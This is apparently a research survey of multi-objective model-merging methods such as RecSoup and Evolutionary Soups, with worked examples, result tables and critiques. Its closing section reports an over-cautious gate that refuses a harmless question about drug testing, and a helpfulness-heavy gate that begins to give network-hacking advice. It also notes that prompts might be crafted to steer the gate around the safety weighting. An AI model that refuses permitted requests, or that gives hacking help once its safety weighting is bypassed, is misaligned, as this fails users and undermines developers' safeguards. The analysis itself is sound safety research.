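Du and colleagues (2024) found a modest benefit. With tuning, PCB-Merging averaged 75.4% on seven language tasks with T5-base, compared with 73.6% for TIES. Removing the between-task score lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while keeping all the updates instead of only the top-scoring ones lowered it by 4.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from pruning itself, not from measuring how much other tasks needed a parameter.

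On Llama 2 models for Chinese, mathematics and code, PCB-Merging averaged 35.1% and TIES 34.2%. The whole lead came from six more correct answers on a coding test with 164 problems. PCB-Merging can also fail with many experts. *SyMerge* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy on image tasks as 75.6% for eight experts, well above task arithmetic's 69.1%. For 20 experts, its accuracy is 52.7%, below task arithmetic's 60.8%.

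### How RecSoup scores a parameter

Jia and colleagues cite PCB-Merging as an inspiration. Their score also combines a parameter's importance to its own objective with its relevance to the others, but it handles conflict differently. If T is expert i's update to one parameter, its self-importance is

T² / ‖τᵢ‖²,

the parameter's share of the squared length of the whole task vector. Its cross-objective relevance is

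|T × (mean of the other experts' updates to that parameter)|.

The final score is β times the self-importance plus (1 − β) times the relevance. RecSoup ranks each expert's parameters by this score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a share ρ of the squared length. It sets the remaining updates to zero.

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95, the scores for expert 1 are as follows.

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
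|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update in τ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Self-importance | 0.760 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| Relevance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | 1.380 | 1.095 | 0.024 | 0.151 |

The ranking is 1, 2, 4, 3. Parameter 1 holds 76% of the squared length, and parameters 1 and 2 together hold 95.06%, so RecSoup stops there and the pruned vector is (2, 1, 0, 0). For expert 2, the ranking is 2, 1, 4, 3. Parameter 4 has the largest update but ranks third. Parameters 2 and 1 together hold 36% of the squared length, so RecSoup continues to parameter 4 and keeps all three nonzero updates.

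Parameter 2 survives in both experts, although their updates conflict, because relevance is an absolute value. Jia and colleagues explain that parameters critical to several objectives often have conflicting updates, since better accuracy may reduce diversity, so they want to measure how strongly a parameter links the objectives, whatever the direction. Keeping both updates suits a trade-off better than sign election does, because the merged update to parameter 2, λ₁ − 2λ₂, moves smoothly from 1 to −2 as the user's preference shifts.

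With three or more objectives, the score can fail to protect a parameter that several of them need, because it averages the other experts' updates before taking the absolute value. If the other two experts change a parameter by 3 and −3, the mean is zero and so is the relevance, even though all the objectives may depend on that parameter.

### The balance depends on the size of the updates

Self-importance is normalised but relevance is not. Doubling every update in both experts leaves self-importance unchanged but quadruples relevance, so the same β has a different effect on large and small updates. If both experts' updates in the example were a third as large, expert 1's ranking would be 1, 2, 3, 4, the same as ranking by size alone. Dividing the relevance values by their sum would stop β's effect from depending on the size of the updates.

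The relevance term may also have less effect than its role in the ranking implies. In the example, pruning by size alone to the same ρ would keep the same parameters for both experts. The two methods differ only if ρ rises slightly, to 0.952. Ranking by size would then keep parameters 1, 2 and 3 of expert 1, while RecSoup would keep 1, 2 and 4. RecSoup would drop parameter 3, with an update of 0.5, and keep parameter 4, with an update of 0.1, because expert 2 changes parameter 4 a lot.

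Ranking parameters by size reaches any given ρ with the fewest parameters, so adding relevance to the ranking keeps at least as many parameters at the same ρ.

With two objectives, both experts have the same relevance values, so a strong relevance term should make their pruned vectors keep many of the same parameters. Jia and colleagues found that pruning reduced the overlap between experts. They present this as successful decoupling, but it also suggests that self-importance largely determined which parameters survived.

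Neither term measures curvature. In the earlier quadratic problem, with the starting model at (0, 0), the task vectors are (1, 1) and (3, −1). At ρ = 0.95, RecSoup prunes nothing and the loss is unchanged. At ρ = 0.9, it deletes expert 2's update to y, which makes up exactly a tenth of that expert's task vector by squared length. The equal merge moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), and its value falls from −3.5 to −5.63 because the deleted update, though small, was in the direction where the second reward is steepest.

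### Results on three datasets and three recommenders

A sequential recommender uses a user's past choices to rank items for them. Jia and colleagues trained one expert for accuracy and one for diversity, which rewards lists that cover more categories with less repetition. They used film data from MovieLens-1M and two Amazon review datasets, one for groceries and one for toys. Their models were the attention-based SASRec and TiSASRec and the recurrent network GRU4Rec. With β = 0.5 and ρ between 0.9 and 0.95, RecSoup typically kept 40–70% of the updates.

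RecSoup also uses a small network to choose λ from μ. One ablation prunes but sets λ = μ, and another learns λ but doesn't prune, so the effects of pruning and of learning λ can be separated. The table gives hypervolumes.

| Dataset and model | Soup | Pruning only | Learned λ only | RecSoup | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.6536 | 0.6675 | 0.7228 | 0.7090 | 0.6604 |
| MovieLens, GRU4Rec | 0.5869 | 0.6051 | 0.5892 | 0.6497 | 0.6569 |
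| MovieLens, TiSASRec | 0.6110 | 0.6128 | 0.6722 | 0.6902 | 0.6755 |
| Grocery, SASRec | 0.5404 | 0.5995 | 0.5437 | 0.6088 | 0.7358 |
| Grocery, GRU4Rec | 0.2566 | 0.2734 | 0.2710 | 0.3305 | 0.6999 |
| Grocery, TiSASRec | 0.4628 | 0.4695 | 0.4735 | 0.4843 | 0.6387 |
| Toys, SASRec | 0.5467 | 0.5416 | 0.5594 | 0.5755 | 0.6120 |
| Toys, GRU4Rec | 0.4211 | 0.4211 | 0.4315 | 0.4315 | 0.6073 |
| Toys, TiSASRec | 0.6110 | 0.6120 | 0.6126 | 0.6148 | 0.6078 |

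Pruning raises hypervolume in seven of the nine settings, both when λ is learned and when it equals μ. The average gain is 0.024 with learned λ and 0.012 with λ equal to μ. With learned λ, about 85% of the total gain comes from three settings: SASRec on groceries, GRU4Rec on groceries, and GRU4Rec on films. The other six gain about 0.006 on average, and the table has no error bars to show whether a difference that small is reliable.

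For SASRec on MovieLens, pruning lowered hypervolume from 0.7228 to 0.7090, the number of distinct trade-offs from 11 to 8, and controllability from 1.00 to 0.91. Across the nine settings, pruning lowered controllability in three and raised it in two. Jia and colleagues call pruning's role "conditional" and suggest that it helps when updates interfere strongly but can remove useful information when the experts are already compatible.

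With pruning and learned coefficients together, RecSoup recovers about a third of the gap between the soup and retraining, averaged over all nine settings, but only a sixth for GRU4Rec on groceries. A simple method that reorders a finished list to make it more varied scored 0.4653 in that setting, well above RecSoup's 0.3305, although it offered only three distinct trade-offs.

In three settings, RecSoup has a higher hypervolume than retraining. Jia and colleagues suggest that merging finds solutions that the retraining runs miss. This is possible, but the higher hypervolume also means that those runs did not find the best front. The training losses are stand-ins for the evaluation metrics, so even a well-optimised retrained model may not have the best scores.

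Jia and colleagues also compared their pruning rule with TIES, using the same merging coefficients and procedure for both. On MovieLens, RecSoup's hypervolume was higher than that of TIES by 4.95% with SASRec, 2.71% with GRU4Rec and 1.78% with TiSASRec. They attribute the gain to cross-objective relevance. Confirming this would require a test in which both rules keep the same number of parameters, because TIES usually keeps only 20% of updates and could do worse just by pruning more.

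Other pruning rules did not improve on the plain soup, which averaged 0.521 over the nine settings. DARE averaged 0.498, CABS 0.504, and LwPTV, a layer-by-layer method, 0.520. RecSoup averaged 0.566, but 0.534 when λ = μ, so learned coefficients account for most of its lead over the soup.

RecSoup also had the best hypervolume when Jia and colleagues replaced diversity with fairness, measured by the difference in recommendation quality between men and women. Pruning raised hypervolume from 0.387 to 0.427 but lowered controllability from 0.78 to 0.67. With accuracy, diversity and fairness together, RecSoup scored 0.615 and the soup 0.602.

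### A theorem that assumes the line is optimal

Jia and colleagues also argue theoretically for merging over parameter generation, in which a second network produces the recommender's parameters for each preference. Their theorem defines the Pareto-optimal set as the straight line between two experts. Let L₀ be the distance between the experts, and suppose the generated parameters move by at most L when the preference changes from 0 to 1. If L < L₀, the generator cannot produce every point on the line.

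This is true because no two of the generator's outputs can be more than L apart, so it cannot produce both experts. The published proof is by contradiction at the midpoint, but it assumes that the generator reproduces both experts exactly, which L < L₀ already rules out. A generator with L = L₀ can follow the whole line, as a merge with λ = μ does. With a larger L, it could also follow a curved Pareto set, which a merge of two experts with coefficients that sum to 1 cannot.

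The assumption also conflicts with the paper's own motivation. Jia and colleagues argue that linear combinations cannot capture the updates for different objectives well, because the two main directions explain less than 45% of the variance among task vectors. That figure doesn't show that models on the line between two experts perform badly, since nearly perpendicular updates have merged well elsewhere. But if the line were the Pareto-optimal set, a plain soup would already cover it and pruning could not improve the front.

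Pruning moves RecSoup off that line. In the four-parameter example, no combination of the pruned vectors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 0, 3) can reproduce expert 1, because both are zero at parameter 3 and expert 1 is not. By the theorem's definition, RecSoup would also fail to cover the Pareto-optimal set.

### What a test on language models would need

The recommenders in these experiments use embeddings and hidden states with only 64 dimensions, and the best settings for them may not work for larger models. He et al. found that merging methods for larger models had to keep more than the usual 5–10% of parameters, possibly because larger models spread knowledge more widely. Scoring parameters takes little compute even in a large model, because it needs only the task vectors, not data or gradients.

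The training method would also change the effect of β, because reinforcement learning produces much smaller updates than supervised training, as *Decouple before Integration* (2026) also finds. If both experts' updates were an eighth as large, relevance would count for only 1/64 as much in RecSoup's score at the same β. A normalised relevance term would be a safer starting point. *Decouple before Integration* also rescales each pruned vector to its original length. RecSoup doesn't, so its pruned vectors can be up to 5% shorter at ρ = 0.9, and a fair comparison would have to match the vectors' lengths.

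Pruning can also remove sparse updates. If reinforcement learning changes a parameter in only one expert, that parameter has zero relevance, so RecSoup ranks it low. Only the requirement to keep a share ρ of the squared length protects it. That requirement may be enough for a few large updates, but not for many small ones that matter together.

TIES alone would be a weak baseline, because its merges barely improved on the base model in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. The experts must also merge without the losses that Wu and colleagues found in reinforcement-trained models.

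A useful test could start with the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness experts from Yang and colleagues. It would build merges for a full range of μ, with and without pruning, and choose λ in the same way for both. It would also prune by size alone to the same number of parameters, repeat the training with several seeds, and include a well-trained model for each μ. If pruning by size did as well as pruning by RecSoup's score, the score's relevance term would be unnecessary. Pruning itself would be unnecessary if an unpruned soup with a well-chosen λ did as well.

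## Can better mixing coefficients make up the shortfall?

In the two-parameter example, a short formula gives the best merge of the two experts for every user. If w is the weight on objective 2, the best coefficient on expert 2 is

5w / (2 + 3w).

Using this formula instead of λ = μ cuts the average loss over the 11 usual preference vectors from 0.46 to 0.14. The remaining 0.14 is span error, which no rule for choosing one coefficient per expert can remove while the coefficients sum to 1. At equal preferences, the optimum takes half of x but four-fifths of y from expert 2. If x and y belonged to different layers of a network, a separate coefficient for each layer would reach the optimum exactly.

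The possible gain from better coefficients therefore depends on whether they vary only with the user's preferences, also from layer to layer, or even from prompt to prompt.

### A small network that maps μ to λ

Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, but a second network can learn an approximation. *Towards Efficient Pareto Set Approximation via Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network, called a router, to turn μ into λ. Each training step draws a random μ, merges the experts using the router's λ, and adjusts the router to lower the μ-weighted loss while the experts stay frozen. The paper's routers have only hundreds of trainable parameters, and training takes a few minutes with two tasks. Once a user has chosen μ, the developer builds the merge and discards the router, so the final model runs as fast as a single expert.

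Jia and colleagues use a router of this kind in RecSoup, and the router accounts for most of RecSoup's gain over a plain soup. Building a recommender for a new μ took less than 0.05 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 to 9.4 milliseconds for a hypernetwork, which generates the parameters themselves.

RecSoup's router gives each expert one coefficient for the whole network, so it can correct only errors in the coefficients. The routers of Tang and colleagues are more flexible because they set separate coefficients for each module they control, usually the feed-forward blocks. But the rest of the network is a fixed merge that doesn't depend on μ, so even a user who cares about only one objective gets a model that differs from that objective's expert.

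Tang and colleagues also prove that the losses of their merge lie within √T·ε of the true Pareto front, where T is the number of objectives and ε is some positive number. Any finite distance satisfies this bound if ε is large enough, so the theorem doesn't show that the merge is close to the front. Tang and colleagues suggest that adding experts with more varied task vectors would shrink ε. With two experts, each module can still only move within a plane.

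Training a router this way also requires a differentiable loss. A reward model scores finished responses, so a router for helpfulness and harmlessness would need reinforcement learning or search.

### Searching for coefficients

A developer can also test many values of λ and keep the merges that score well. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values, instead of picking them at random. Its method, MOBO-Merge, first tests the original models and a few merges. It then fits a Gaussian process for each objective to predict the score at untested coefficients and how uncertain that prediction is. The next trial uses the coefficients with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, and the method repeats this 100 times. Each user can then pick from the resulting set of models.

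For both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, Agarwal and colleagues merged versions specialised in instruction following and mathematics, with or without a third for code. They searched for coefficients using 30% of the questions in each benchmark and scored the fronts on the other 70%. The linear merge has one coefficient per model, while the block-wise merge divides the layers into four groups, each with its own coefficients. The table gives average hypervolumes over ten runs, which are comparable only within a row.

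| Models merged | Linear, guided | Linear, random | Block-wise, guided | Block-wise, random | TIES, guided | TIES, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, three | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Llama, two | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| Llama, three | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.006 |

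A linear merge of two models has only one coefficient to choose, and 100 random draws already cover its range densely, so guiding the search adds almost nothing.

The comparison between linear and block-wise merges is more relevant to span error, because both combine the same experts. Under guided search, using separate coefficients for four groups of layers raised hypervolume in every row, by 2% to 47%, so a single coefficient per model had missed some attainable outcomes. The percentages probably exaggerate the difference because the reference points are close to the models' scores. The objectives are also skills that conflict less directly than helpfulness and harmlessness.

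More coefficients help only if the search can find good values for them. With random search, the block-wise merges of Llama did worse than the linear ones. Guided search also had a small advantage because it ran its initial trials in addition to the 100.

### Adding a low-rank part that depends on μ

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, keep the experts' coefficients the same for every user and add a small trainable part that responds to μ. The parameters of each module are

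θ₀ + Σλₖτₖ + ΣμₖMₖ.

Each Mₖ is a low-rank matrix for one objective, and these matrices share most of their parameters. In the ViT-B/32 image model, they add 0.5% to the size of the network. Training draws random values of μ and minimises a smooth version of the Tchebyshev distance. The developer can then delete the experts and keep only one merged model and these matrices, whereas building a new merge with a soup requires every expert's task vector.

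One version of the method needs no data because it defines objective k as the squared distance between the merged parameters and a scaled copy of expert k. Squared distance weights every direction in parameter space equally, so this version assumes that all the rewards have the same curvature. Under that assumption, the best compromises lie on straight lines between the scaled experts. The data-free version can therefore only approximate a scaled soup using less storage, and it cannot correct span error.

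The other version uses unlabelled test images and minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Image classifiers tend to be more accurate when they are confident. But confidence would be a poor guide for an assistant, which can be confident in an answer that is neither helpful nor harmless.

Chen and Kwok merged eight image classifiers this way. AdaMerging, an earlier method that also tunes its coefficients by entropy, averaged 80.1% accuracy. Adding the low-rank part raised this to 84.9% at equal preferences. When each task in turn received half the total weight, accuracy on the favored task averaged 85.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training extra parameters on the test images, and only a little from adapting to the user's preferences.

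Pareto Merging also does worse than a soup at the extremes. With two tasks, its model for a user who cared only about classifying satellite scenes was 94.8% accurate. A soup would give that user the expert itself, which scores 96.1%.

### Correcting the final features

*From Parameter to Representation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReACT, which corrects the merged model's features and leaves its parameters unchanged. These features form a vector that the network computes just before its final classification layer. In ViT-B/32, the vector has 512 entries.

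For each task, ReACT runs unlabelled images through the merged model and the task's expert. It then finds the matrix Wₖ that best maps the merged model's features to the expert's, with a penalty that keeps Wₖ close to one that preserves lengths and angles. For a user with preferences μ, the best single correction is

W = (ΣμₖWₖCₖ)(ΣμₖCₖ)⁻¹.

The matrix Cₖ measures how strongly the merged model's features vary, and vary together, on task k. The formula has the same structure as the optimum for quadratic rewards, with Cₖ in place of the curvature Hₖ, because the error that ReACT minimises is quadratic in W. A network's full curvature matrix is far too large to compute, but ReACT makes the curvature-weighted average practical by applying it to a single small layer, for which Cₖ has only 512 rows and columns.

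Leaving out the curvature lowers hypervolume, as expected. In a test where one task had priority, Wu, Yang and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain average ΣμₖWₖ, and hypervolume fell from 70.2 to 67.6. Accuracy on the priority task rose slightly, but accuracy on the others dropped by about five points.

The table compares ReACT with Pareto Merging on the eight classifiers. Both methods start from AdaMerging. In the last two rows, each task's accuracy comes from the model that favours that task.

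| Preference | Pareto Merging | ReACT |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Half the weight on one task | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| All the weight on one task | 82.7% | 88.6% |

The experts average 90.5%, so ReACT nearly matches them at the extremes. Preparing it for eight tasks took 0.056 GPU-hours, about 1/36 of the time Pareto Merging took. Even with a tenth of the test images, it beat Pareto Merging in the last two rows.

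Wu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a mostly linear distortion, and they tested it only on image classifiers. An assistant differs because helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same prompts, so every Cₖ would be identical and the formula would reduce to the plain average. The corrected features would approximate the μ-weighted average of the experts' features. If the experts shared their last layer, this would approximate averaging their logits, as MOD does, but without running all the experts. It is not yet known whether a linear correction is accurate enough for that.

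### Hierarchical experts

The next two methods let the coefficients depend on the prompt as well. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents HoE, which stores each single-objective expert as a low-rank adapter and adds two kinds of component for intermediate preferences.

HoE adds two kinds of component to the single-objective experts. The first is an extra adapter for a particular trade-off, such as equal weights, made by merging the experts with a conflict-aware method that needs no training. The second is a set of routers, each for one preference vector. A router has a single linear layer at every module, which takes the current hidden state and outputs the adapters' coefficients for that module. Reinforcement learning trains the routers while the adapters stay frozen. For a new preference vector μ, HoE finds the nearest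 stored preference vectors and mixes their components.

Li and colleagues found that HoE produced better fronts than soups and MOD in all seven two-objective comparisons. With five equally weighted objectives, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for a soup.

Much of this gain may have little to do with the prompt. In the ablation, adding one router to the single-objective experts improved the front modestly, while adding one extra adapter improved it substantially near that adapter's own trade-off. Two extra adapters came close to matching retraining. The extra adapters act as experts for the middle of the range, much like the blended backbones in Bone Soup.

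Kong and colleagues also found no advantage over soups when they ran HoE on their own three tasks. HoE's average μ-weighted reward was slightly below that of a soup with λ = μ on all three, although they ran HoE only once.

### The gate in Evolutionary Soups

Evolutionary Soups, the method of Kong and colleagues, also lets the prompt and the layer determine the coefficients. Each expert is a low-rank adapter on the feed-forward blocks of a shared model. A small network called a gate reads the hidden state h that leaves the attention part of a layer and produces one coefficient per expert. The output of the block is then

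FFN(h) + Σλᵢ(h)Δᵢ(h),

where FFN is the shared model's feed-forward block and Δᵢ is the change that expert i makes to its output. The same gate serves every layer, but it gives different coefficients because the hidden states differ. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, and the gate can set some of them to exactly zero.

A soup averages the experts' weights once, before any prompt is given. Combining the experts' outputs inside the network allows the coefficients to be recomputed at every layer and for every token, which no single set of merged weights can reproduce. With fixed coefficients, adding up the adapters' outputs in a single linear layer gives the same result as averaging their multiplied-out matrices. Because the coefficients change, the experts have to stay in memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each adapter adds 0.19 GB to a base of 14 GB. Kong and colleagues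 list the computation as proportional to the number of experts, as with MOD.

### Evolving the gates

Kong and colleagues evolve a population of gates that make different trade-offs, instead of giving the gate μ as an input. They use 20 gates for two objectives and 40 for three, and the experts stay frozen throughout. Each generation has four steps.

1. Pairs of gates produce offspring. Each of an offspring's parameters comes from one of its two parents at random, and some then receive random noise.
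2. Parents and offspring all answer the same 1,024 fresh prompts, and reward models score the answers.
3. The method discards every gate that another gate beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest.
4. From the remaining gates, it builds the next generation one at a time, always adding the gate that increases hypervolume most.

For example, suppose three gates score (1, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 1), the reference point is (0, 0), and only two gates can be kept. The balanced gate dominates an area of 0.36 on its own, and each of the others dominates 0.30, so the balanced gate is chosen first. Adding either of the others then increases the area by 0.12, for a total of 0.48.

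Kong and colleagues state that this selection never lowers hypervolume on the prompts it uses, but the same example shows that it can. Together, the two lopsided gates have a hypervolume of 0.51. If they made up the previous generation and the balanced gate were new, the method would replace one of them with the balanced gate, and hypervolume would fall to 0.48. Greedy selection guarantees only about 63% of the best possible hypervolume, though the error may matter little with 20 or 40 gates.

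Each generation scores the gates on fresh prompts, so a mediocre gate is unlikely to survive for long by luck, but the repeated scoring takes a lot of compute. On the Assistant task, scoring 40 gates on 1,024 prompts for 105 generations takes 4.3 million responses, not counting offspring. Across the three tasks, the search took 350 GPU-hours, more than twice the 152 spent on training the experts. About 20 of the study's retrained models could have been trained in the same 350 hours. Evolutionary Soups therefore saves much less compute over retraining than a plain soup does, although the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of users.

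To serve a user, the developer looks up the average rewards of each gate in the final population and picks the gate with the highest μ-weighted reward or the smallest Tchebyshev distance. Kong and colleagues prove that this gate is the best in the population for that user, but this follows directly from how the developer picks it, and experiments are still needed to show whether the population contains a good gate.

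### Results on three tasks

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on Beaver, Summary and Assistant, averaged over the tested preferences. Each cell lists the μ-weighted reward (higher is better), then the Tchebyshev distance (lower is better).

| Method | Beaver | Summary | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, λ = μ | 0.75, 0.19 | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.17 |
| MOD | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.17 |
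| HoE | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.22 | 0.69, 0.18 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.78, 0.14 | 0.73, 0.16 | 0.73, 0.15 |
| Retrained for each μ | 0.71, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.27 | 0.75, 0.16 |

Among the methods that adapt to μ without retraining, Evolutionary Soups has the best average on every task by both measures. Its Tchebyshev distance is 28%, 20% and 12% lower than the best alternative's, which fits the improvement of about 20% in the paper's abstract. Its gains in weighted reward are smaller, between 3% and 9%.

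On Beaver, most of the gain is at intermediate preferences. At equal preferences, the weighted reward rises from 0.52 for the soup to 0.61, while at the two extremes the methods score almost the same. On the other tasks, the evolved gates sometimes do worse at the extremes. For a user of the Assistant models who cared only about helpfulness, the best gate would score 0.89 and the helpfulness expert 0.95. A gate could in principle match the expert by selecting it everywhere, but none in the final population scored as high.

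The comparison is uneven because Evolutionary Soups picks the best of its gates for each μ, while the soup has to use λ = μ. At six of the nine mixed preferences on Beaver, one of the soup's own experts would serve the user better than the merge does, even if that expert scored zero on the other objective. Letting the soup use an expert in those cases would close about a fifth of the gap in average reward, and choosing the best λ for every μ could close more. The soup and Evolutionary Soups had three seeds, while every other method had a single run.

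Kong and colleagues treat retraining as an upper bound, but on Beaver and Summary the retrained models get a lower weighted reward than the plain soup. Poor training is at least part of the cause on Beaver, where the model retrained for safety alone scored 0.65 on safety, while the safety expert, which had the same objective, scored 0.96.

Retraining comes out ahead only on Assistant, by 0.015 in weighted reward, and even there its Tchebyshev distance is worse. It plausibly leads there because frozen experts limit what any gate can achieve. The true gap may be larger, since each user could also choose the best of the 21 retrained models. Closing the gap would probably require training the experts and the gate together, as Kong and colleagues suggest.

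### Which part of the method helps?

The ablations used Beaver and two base models. Each cell gives the μ-weighted reward and the hypervolume.

| Variant | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.776, 0.807 | 0.806, 0.888 |
| Standard evolutionary selection | 0.771, 0.786 | 0.802, 0.879 |
| One set of coefficients for all layers | 0.750, 0.654 | 0.804, 0.871 |
| Gradient training | 0.743, 0.603 | 0.797, 0.846 |

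Using one set of coefficients for all layers removes nearly all of the advantage over a soup on LLaMA, but on Qwen it lowers weighted reward by only 0.002 and hypervolume by only 2%. The benefit of layer-specific coefficients therefore depends heavily on the base model, and two models are too few to tell which result is typical.

The variant with one set of coefficients still adapts to each prompt, but on LLaMA it averaged 0.750, the same as a soup that ignores the prompt. Gains in the earlier oracle experiment had reached 13% on this task. Either the gate could not predict the best λ from the prompt, or much of the oracle's gain came from noise in the reward model.

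The numbers for the gradient result come from HoE, which has a different router, trains it separately for different preferences and combines them differently. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

Kong and colleagues also gave the evolved gates further gradient training, which improved some and made others worse. They trained each gate for the preference under which it scored highest. For a weighted sum, that preference puts all the weight on the gate's best objective, so even a gate that had evolved to be balanced would be trained for one extreme, and some decline was to be expected. A fairer test would train each gate for the users it serves.

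### What the expansion theorem assumes

Kong and colleagues prove that gates with layer- and prompt-dependent coefficients can reach outcomes that no fixed λ, and no single λ per prompt, can match or beat. These gates can do at least as well as any fixed λ because a gate can output the same coefficients for every layer and prompt.

The claim that coefficients set by a gate do strictly better than fixed ones depends on further assumptions. The best coefficients must differ between prompts and between layers. The hidden state at each layer must contain everything needed to determine that layer's best coefficients, and those coefficients must change continuously with it. The gate must also be wide enough to approximate this relationship, and the one in the experiments, with a single hidden layer of 256 units, may not be.

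The evidence that different prompts need different mixtures is the oracle experiment, which can't separate real differences from reward noise. To argue that layers also need different mixtures, Kong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found syntax in BERT's early layers and meaning in its later ones. This shows that the layers have different functions, but not that they need different mixtures of helpfulness and safety. The near-tie on Qwen suggests that layers sometimes need almost the same mixture.

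Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a better gate exists. It doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement or that evolution will find the gate.

### A dial that also turns towards less safety

Kong and colleagues warn that their method, which lets users trade helpfulness against safety, also lets anyone who has the experts and the evolved gates switch to a less safe configuration with almost no effort and no retraining. They describe the method as a research framework, not a recipe for deployment.

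In one example, the prompt asked how to hack a computer network. The gate with the highest helpfulness reward began to give advice, the balanced gate refused but pointed to legitimate resources on network security, and the safest gate only refused. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, rated their harmlessness at 0.30, 0.95 and 1.00, respectively. It rated the helpfulness of the first two at 0.45 and 0.40, so the first gate was much less safe than the balanced one but only slightly more helpful.

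At the opposite extreme, the safest gate can make the model refuse unnecessarily. When asked whether it knew much about drug testing, the model refused to answer with that gate but explained the subject with the other two. The judge considered all three responses completely harmless.

Most of the risk comes from the experts rather than the gate. A developer who trains an expert on helpfulness alone has already made the least cautious model in the set, and anyone with a plain soup can select it by setting λ = (1, 0). The gate's coefficients can't be negative, so it can't reverse the safety training as negative weights did with MOD. A developer can also limit the values of μ it accepts while the experts stay on its own servers, but not once they are public.

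When coefficients depend on the prompt, a user who cannot change μ may still be able to write a prompt that shifts the gate towards the helpfulness expert, a risk that a soup doesn't have. Kong and colleagues make no claim about adversarial or unfamiliar prompts and advise retesting the selected gates before using them in a new domain.
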